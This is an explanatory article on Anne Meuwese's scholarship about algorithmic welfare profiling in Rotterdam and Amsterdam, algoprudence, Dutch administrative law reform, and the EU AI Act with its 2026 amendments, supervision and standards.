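Rotterdam and Amsterdam served as test cases. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine to check whether they were still entitled to benefits. The model ranked every recipient by risk, and officials selected about 1,000 people on average, Lighthouse Reports found. It combined more than 60 characteristics in a way that made it very hard to tell what any one of them contributed. Amsterdam's pilot, which began in 2022, scored new applications. Its model added up a separate score for each characteristic, so officials could see what each one contributed, but they could not easily see how the model had calculated each score. The city decided in early 2024 not to adopt the system.

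Some faults were easy to identify. Rotterdam's training data, for example, did not represent young people properly, which conflicts with the duty of care. Other questions had no clear answer, such as whether a city may consider how many children someone has or how assertive an official thought they were. Low literacy and postcode correlate with a migration background, but nearly every characteristic correlates to some degree with a protected one, so statistics alone can't show which ones a city may use. The duty to give reasons is also hard to apply, because a statistical explanation means little to most citizens. In her 2022 study on digitalisation and administrative law for the European Parliament, Meuwese had discussed how hard it is to turn statistical reasoning into legal reasoning.

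She and her co-authors saw an impasse because judges depend on the cases that reach them, legislators should not write very detailed rules, and the data protection authority had done little of the explaining it had announced. They proposed algoprudence as an alternative. It consists of public, reasoned judgments on particular uses of algorithms, and others can apply these judgments to similar cases or criticise them. The word is modelled on "jurisprudence" in the sense of case law, but algoprudence is not binding and has no hierarchy of courts. Unlike a collection of best practices, it requires those who judge a case to argue why a choice is right.

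The foundation Algorithm Audit had already produced an example, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination"; El Aazani, Dechesne et al., 2023), which gave a five-member committee's advice on the Rotterdam case. The committee accepted algorithmic profiling under strict conditions, alongside random samples and profiles drawn up by experts. Random samples matter because a city that keeps checking the same group will keep finding mistakes in it, and a model trained on the results will rate that group as ever riskier.

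The committee judged 17 characteristics and accepted six, including age, living arrangements and missing an appointment. It rejected the other eleven, including postcode, gender, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness. It also rejected Rotterdam's type of model. A municipality should be able to tell people that it selected them because of their age range and living arrangements. With Rotterdam's model, it could tell them only how many of the decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no tests) had selected them on each ground.

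Low literacy may well predict mistakes on a form, and the committee was more open to using it if the city wanted to offer help. But it based its advice on the assumption that re-examination was mainly a form of strict control, in which case singling out people who read poorly would be unfair. This is a good argument for judging algorithms in context, since whether a variable is acceptable can depend on which office uses the model.

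Meuwese was not on the committee and does not appear in its acknowledgements, but she was a prominent contributor to the panel discussion when the foundation presented the report, according to Universiteit Leiden (2023). She then helped to develop the concept in the article. Her co-authors Jurriaan Parie and Ariën Voogt were on the foundation's board, and she was on its advisory board, which may be the advisory board that her staff page mentions without naming. All three were therefore promoting an idea that their own foundation was putting into practice, which they disclosed. Their evidence that other authorities were already learning from the Rotterdam advice was anecdotal. They also left open who may issue such judgments, and if anyone may, a municipality could pick the one it likes best.

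A more basic objection is to the case-by-case approach itself. NL Times reported on a commission that criticised Dutch debate for dwelling on isolated incidents and neglecting whether profiling is appropriate at all. The commission cited a 2023 judgment in which an appeal court barred the border police from selecting people for identity checks by skin colour. The government did not think the judgment affected data-driven profiling in general. The commission was not responding to Meuwese, but its example shows how easily an authority can treat even a binding judgment as limited to the facts of its case, and algoprudence has less force than a judgment. In defence of algoprudence, the Rotterdam committee did ask whether profiling was acceptable in welfare checks before it considered the variables, although it had no power to stop a city that disagreed.

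### Changing the General Administrative Law Act

Legislation on algorithms would bind authorities. In 2024 the Dutch government asked for views on whether the General Administrative Law Act (*Algemene wet bestuursrecht*), which contains the basic rules for government decisions, needed provisions on algorithms. Meuwese and several colleagues sent a response, and four of them developed their ideas in "The A is for algorithm".

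al Khatib and colleagues gave a more precise account of the longer path that Meuwese had described in her lecture. They distinguished algorithms that take formal decisions from those that select cases for a check. Formal decisions can be fully automatic if people have written the rules in advance. For example, unemployment benefit requires that someone is "available to accept work". Software can't apply that phrase as it stands, so the designers might turn it into a minimum number of job applications. They have then made policy, perhaps without calling it that, and the software applies their choice to everyone.

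Selection for a check has six phases:

1. Developers design the algorithm.
2. The authority fits it into its working methods, including what officials see on their screens and what their instructions tell them to do with a score.
3. The algorithm selects cases.
4. Officials investigate them.
5. An official takes the formal decision.
6. The citizen can object and go to court.

Mistakes in the design phase can affect everything that follows. In the benefits scandal, past checks had more often found errors in applications from parents who paid a small share of the childcare costs themselves, so the model came to treat a small contribution as a sign of risk. A parent who objected years later to a repayment demand would have had no reason to mention this. Officials might not correct such errors either. Research the four authors cited suggests that staff in more hierarchical organisations depart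 from an algorithm's output less often.

They wanted the legislature to change the duty to give reasons and the rules on policy guidelines without waiting for practice to settle. They argued that the AI Act would not be enough because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and Dutch authorities use many such systems. However, legal scholars disagree about how algorithms relate to policy guidelines, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers that the existing duty to give reasons already requires transparency, although it too wants an explicit provision. Meuwese had said in her lecture that such a provision could send an important signal but would still tie the explanation to a formal decision.

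In 2025 she returned to what authorities must tell people about profiling, publishing the report *Informatierechten bij profilering* ("Information rights in profiling") with Z. Bazzi, S. Brinkman and F. Çapkurt, and a roadmap of the same name with Brinkman and Çapkurt. The university's news headline described them as tools to help public authorities be more transparent about algorithmic profiling. This aim is more modest than a personal page for every citizen, but an authority can act on it without first building a new digital system.

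### WetSuite and generative AI

WetSuite, Meuwese's text-analysis project for legal researchers, works mainly with documents that parliament, government and the courts have already published. It receives funding from a Dutch programme for digital infrastructure in the social sciences and humanities. Leiden University's current profile of Meuwese also mentions new types of legal text, but it describes the project's aims and lists no finished datasets or software. Public documents can show how legislators and judges reason, but they can't fill the gap Meuwese described in her lecture because most individual decisions remain unpublished.

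Her views on generative AI date mostly from 2023. While preparing the lecture, she asked ChatGPT about the main gaps in research on administrative law. She agreed with its answer, which included how the law works in practice and how much discretion officials have, but considered it of very limited value for filling such gaps. It could summarise existing knowledge, but its claims were hard to verify or trace, and there was a risk of plagiarism. She thought it more useful for filling in spreadsheets and for improving or translating texts, and expected specialised applications that would run on an organisation's own servers with protected data. These remarks concern the ChatGPT of April 2023, whose stated knowledge cutoff was September 2021, and are of little use for judging what later systems can do.

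Meuwese's 2023 article "WetGPT?" asks whether a language model can write laws. In the lecture, she said that such a model makes very advanced predictions but presents the result as a text that a person seems to have written. Her remark suggests one reason for caution, since a draft statute could read well although nobody had made the choices in it. In a 2025 book chapter, she and Mariette Lokin asked whether the digitalisation of legislation calls for an "act on legislation", which would be meta-regulation (rules about regulation) in statutory form. Meuwese's book on generative AI is due in early 2027.

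## The EU AI Act and its application in the Netherlands

The AI Act regulates AI mainly as a product, much as EU law already regulates toys and lifts. The greater the risk, the more a company or authority has to do before it sells or uses a system. The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, including those that authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry hardly any new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers can build into many products.

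Some of the Act's most important duties do not apply yet. Its first amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems six days before these would have taken effect, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explained. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* dates to 2 December 2026. The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as the data protection scholar Julia Krämer noted in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *When regulation meets reality* (2026). The rules on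 general-purpose models, which date from August 2025, became enforceable the same day, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

### Early views of the proposal

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Meuwese and Johan Wolswinkel, her former collaborator at Tilburg, responded almost immediately in a blog post. They considered the proposal a work in progress and a significant step forward, according to Leiden University's *Blog Anne Meuwese on European AI regulation*.

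Meuwese discussed the proposal's strengths and weaknesses that summer in an interview with Frank Rensen for *The future of European AI regulation*. She thought its definition of AI was broader than the one many experts use. The definition mentioned statistical approximation, so an ordinary Excel sheet might have counted as AI. She and her Leiden colleague Tycho de Graaf were less critical of the proposal's complexity, which they thought mainly reflected the complexity of AI itself. They welcomed the choice of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and its coverage of governments as well as companies. Governments and companies often work closely together on AI, so rules for only one of them would have missed part of what happens.

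In a 2022 article in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, Meuwese and Wolswinkel predicted that the proposed AI Act would become law. They expected its definitions and wording to change but its main lines to survive, especially the "pyramid shape". The Act is usually pictured as a pyramid, with the few banned practices at the top, high-risk systems below them, then systems with only transparency duties, and the many low-risk systems at the bottom. They also thought the EU was positioning itself to lead the world in regulating AI. If companies everywhere adapted their products to European rules because the European market is so big, which lawyers call the Brussels effect, the EU could make up for its lack of technical and economic influence.

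In Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese on EU's impending AI regulation* (2023), Meuwese said that Europe was "eager to set the standard" and that the alternative was to let Big Tech determine the playing field. But she said the Commission had used a "very standard toolbox", treating AI as a product that, like cars and aeroplanes, must meet certain conditions before it can enter the market. She was positive about the rules but wondered how they would work for products that change all the time. She asked what would count as a substantial change, after which a provider might need new approval, and what would happen if a user modified the system.

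The final Act partly settles the last question. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. What counts as a substantial modification is still very much open to dispute.

### Why the pyramid misleads

In *De Europese AI-verordening* ("The European AI regulation"), subtitled "more complex than a pyramid", Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) looked back at three years of negotiations. Their prediction about the Act's categories had come true, as the levels of the pyramid survived. But they concluded that another metaphor might now describe the Act better, since many systems no longer have a single place in the pyramid.

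General-purpose models did much to complicate the AI Act's risk pyramid. The 2021 proposal focused on AI built for a particular task, because hardly anyone was thinking about tools like ChatGPT at the time. The risk of a language model is harder to assess than that of software that ranks job applicants, because the model may end up in that software, in a chatbot and in a video game. A model is also not an AI system in the legal sense until other components, such as a user interface, are added. The legislature therefore gave general-purpose models their own chapter, with additional safety duties for those that pose a "systemic risk", judged mainly but not only by computing power. A system that contains a general-purpose model can also be high-risk. Meuwese and Wolswinkel compared the new rules to a sauce poured over the whole pyramid.

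They also saw that the rules for general-purpose models had to be much weaker than those for high-risk systems. The training data of a high-risk system must be as free of errors as possible, which is hard to imagine for a model trained on text from the entire internet. Providers of general-purpose models only have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Banning the models was not a realistic option, and European companies, led by France's Mistral, were just beginning to build their own. Open-source models, which some of those companies relied on, got exemptions.

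The high-risk level has also become more complicated. A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift, or because it has one of the listed uses in eight areas, including education, work, policing, migration and public services. But a system with a listed use is exempt from most of the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, while a study by Applied AI found that 18% of the systems in its sample were.

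Other provisions have little to do with product safety. People can complain to a supervisory authority about any breach and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of a decision about them. Organisations have to work on their staff's "AI literacy". Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought these additions had more in common with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives rights to individuals. The additions also shift attention from providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, to deployers, who use them under their own responsibility.

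The two authors traced much of this awkwardness to the EU treaties, which contain no specific power to regulate AI. The legislature therefore had to rely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise rules for the internal market. This made product-safety law a second-best choice. It was at least supposed to place the burden on industry in a form that industry could handle, but the authors thought even this advantage was now in doubt.

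Only the bans still seemed to them a clearly defined category, and even these have conditions. Social scoring, for example, is illegal only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the data were collected.

The European Commission still uses the pyramid on its website. The picture works well enough as a first introduction, but a company or municipality that uses it to look up its duties could easily miss some. The 2026 amendments have made this worse in at least one respect. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026) ("Digital omnibus on AI"), the Commission would be able to limit certain requirements for AI in products if other EU product laws already offer equivalent protection. A manufacturer may then have to read several laws together to find out what applies. The amendments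 also require organisations only to take measures to support AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure it.

### What it means for public authorities

Many of the listed high-risk uses are typical of government, such as assessing asylum applications or reclaiming benefits. But an authority first has to determine whether its software is AI. Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought people too readily assumed that the Act covers every algorithm. They cited a member of the European Parliament who had said that the technical methods behind the childcare benefits scandal were now illegal. The final definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. "The A is for algorithm" called for national legislation to fill this gap.

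The Act prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits, but this ban does not cover administrative offences, which is important for welfare authorities. The European Parliament wanted to include these offences, but the proposal failed. Had it succeeded, it might have affected some of the fraud checks that Dutch authorities have carried out with risk scores.

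Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system must first assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The right to an explanation applies to individual decisions, so it is doubtful whether it would help someone whom a model had only selected for a check.

An authority is also a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that orders a custom-made risk model may therefore have to meet the provider's much longer list of duties.

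Meuwese and Wolswinkel read the Act as harmonising providers' duties completely, but the Dutch legislature can impose further duties on deployers of high-risk systems. It is less clear whether a member state may go beyond transparency duties for low-risk systems. The Act's categories had also begun to influence how people in the Netherlands dealt with other algorithms, and Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought its requirements might spread in the same way. An authority could then apply the high-risk requirements to a simple rule-based system because its own policy requires it, even though EU law does not.

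They warned that this uncertainty might lead organisations to do more than the law requires to be safe, as many did under the GDPR, or to avoid AI altogether, particularly because it is hard to predict what being a deployer will involve. An authority could end up doing paperwork for harmless software or giving up a tool that would have helped citizens.

One of the 2026 amendments could make it easier for authorities to check their systems for discrimination. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, and only in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers of these systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, under the same strict safeguards. They cited tools for assessing government permit applications, which can exclude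 certain groups from public services. The change addresses part of the problem auditors faced at DUO, the student-finance agency, but it covers only AI and only cases where using such data is strictly necessary.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated its own treaty on AI at about the same time. Its Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law obliges countries to protect people against violations of their rights. In 2023 Meuwese considered this the smarter approach for citizens. She asked what people could do if their municipality discriminated against them with an AI system that met all the European product requirements. In the interview with Leiden University, she said it would be difficult to bring a case under the AI Act and more obvious to go to an administrative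 court and claim discrimination. She expected the treaty to make it much easier for citizens to get justice.

The 2024 article gives reasons to doubt this, at least within the EU. The Commission worked hard during the negotiations to make the treaty fit the Act. An early draft required every party to be able to ban certain uses of AI, which EU countries could not have promised because the Act largely harmonises the rules. The final text only requires countries to assess whether a ban is needed. When the EU decided to sign, it declared that it would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. A Dutch citizen who invokes the treaty may therefore have to rely on the product rules whose limits Meuwese had pointed out.

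Meuwese and Wolswinkel were more interested in what the EU could gain. The declaration presents AI as a matter for the EU more firmly than Article 114 justifies. It also makes other countries more likely to use the Act as a blueprint, because the treaty contains little detail. The treaty route might spread European rules more reliably than the Brussels effect, which depends on companies choosing to follow them. The first signatories, in September 2024, included the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. Meuwese compared the Act and the treaty again in 2025, with Miguel Presno Linera.

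### Standards, supervisors and sandboxes

National legislatures have little say over what the Act requires of providers, and even the EU legislature left much of the detail to standards organisations. At the Commission's request, these organisations write technical standards for high-risk systems, and the law presumes that a system that meets the standards also meets the corresponding requirements. Meuwese and Wolswinkel concluded that the real harmonisation happens in these organisations, and mentioned that other scholars had called this the privatisation of AI regulation. Member states can encourage their authorities to take part in the work, and can notify the Commission if they think a finished standard falls short.

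The standards were supposed to be ready in spring 2025. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that both the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and inspection were late. According to the recitals, these delays had made the burden on organisations heavier than expected. Meuwese and Wolswinkel had warned in 2024 that the Act would not immediately offer legal certainty because so many standards, guidelines and codes were still unfinished.

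Member states have a larger role in enforcement. Each must appoint at least one authority to approve and monitor external inspection bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority. A market surveillance authority can investigate a system and order the company or public body responsible to correct it, and it usually has a role in imposing fines. In 2024 Meuwese and Wolswinkel considered the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the strongest candidate because it already presented itself as the coordinating supervisor for algorithms and AI. They expected other supervisors to keep a role for AI in products they already inspect. During the negotiations, the Dutch government had pushed for the text to refer to market surveillance authorities in the plural, which suggests that it never intended to give one body all the work.

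Dividing supervision among several bodies lets specialists supervise the products they know, such as lifts, but someone with a complaint may not know which body to contact. In June 2024, the data protection authority and the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) called for cooperation and quick decisions. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to adopt rules on penalties. The Netherlands needs an implementing act to appoint its supervisors and give them powers. Meuwese discussed the draft act in *RegelMaat* in 2026.

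Each country also has to set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which developers can try out AI systems under official supervision. In the 2024 article, Meuwese and Wolswinkel noted that those preparing the Dutch sandbox saw it mostly as a help desk for questions about complying with the Act. They found the official Dutch term for the sandbox, roughly "test environment for regulation", unfortunate, though they weren't sure it had caused the confusion. A help desk is useful to a small company that can't afford a lawyer, but it won't show how a new system behaves. Meuwese also wrote about the Act's support for innovation in a 2025 commentary. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies.

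### How much the Act leaves to providers

Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung (2025) are much more critical of the Act. In *The European Union's AI Act*, they argued that it leaves essential tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. The provider of a system on the high-risk list can still decide that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid most of the requirements. If the requirements do apply, the provider identifies the risks and judges whether those that remain are acceptable, though the people who would suffer the harm might well judge differently. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can carry out their own evaluations and need no licence.

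Smuha and Yeung did not expect much from the fundamental rights assessment either. The Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it, and they feared that deployers would just tick boxes.

They called the model meta-regulation, here meaning that the government regulates how companies regulate themselves. As with the Commission's impact assessments, the party that wants to go ahead provides the analysis.

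Meuwese and Wolswinkel also pointed out that providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance, and that standards organisations fill in the requirements. They too saw Article 114 as an awkward legal basis, although Smuha and Yeung went further and suggested that it might expose parts of the Act to annulment. Meuwese's example of the discriminating municipality fits Smuha and Yeung's view that a system can satisfy technical requirements and still violate someone's rights. Krämer similarly said in 2026 that product-safety law is good at finding technical errors but may struggle with structural problems such as discrimination.

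Smuha and Yeung worry most that providers will do too little, whereas Meuwese and Wolswinkel ended their article with the risk that organisations will do too much or give up on AI. Both could happen at once, if a cautious municipality abandons a useful system while a less scrupulous supplier declares its own system harmless. The main duties for high-risk AI systems have been postponed, so there is little practical experience to show which problem will be bigger.

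Smuha and Yeung focus on industry, but the criticism of self-assessment may matter even more in public law. If a city is the provider of its own risk model, it judges whether the risks to its own residents are acceptable. Residents can't switch to another city's welfare office as they might to another company's product. National rules for deployers and ordinary administrative law could limit the city's freedom, which is a good reason not to treat the AI Act as a complete code for government algorithms.

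### AIAction

Smuha and Yeung observed that many of the Act's key terms are vague and will get their meaning only when people apply them. Meuwese and Francien Dechesne, a co-author of the Rotterdam advice on welfare profiling, are studying how this happens in the Netherlands. Their NWO-funded project, "The Artificial Intelligence Act in action", began in January 2026. According to Leiden University's *Funding for research on AI Act*, they are working with a postdoctoral researcher on how the Act is implemented and interpreted.

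The project studies how the Act is interpreted from the bottom up. A software company, a municipality and a standards committee may each have to decide what "human oversight" requires, and if enough of them agree, their answer could become the working rule. Meuwese and Dechesne also want to learn what makes legislation good when its subject relies on statistics and computation. Meuwese's thesis was also about the quality of lawmaking, but here she is examining a law after its adoption.

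Leiden University lists no results from the project on Meuwese's staff page. Because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have been postponed, the researchers will at first see organisations preparing for them. Early interpretations may not last. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expected that someone would eventually ask the Court of Justice to rule on the definition of AI, and a narrow ruling could release organisations from duties they had spent years preparing for.
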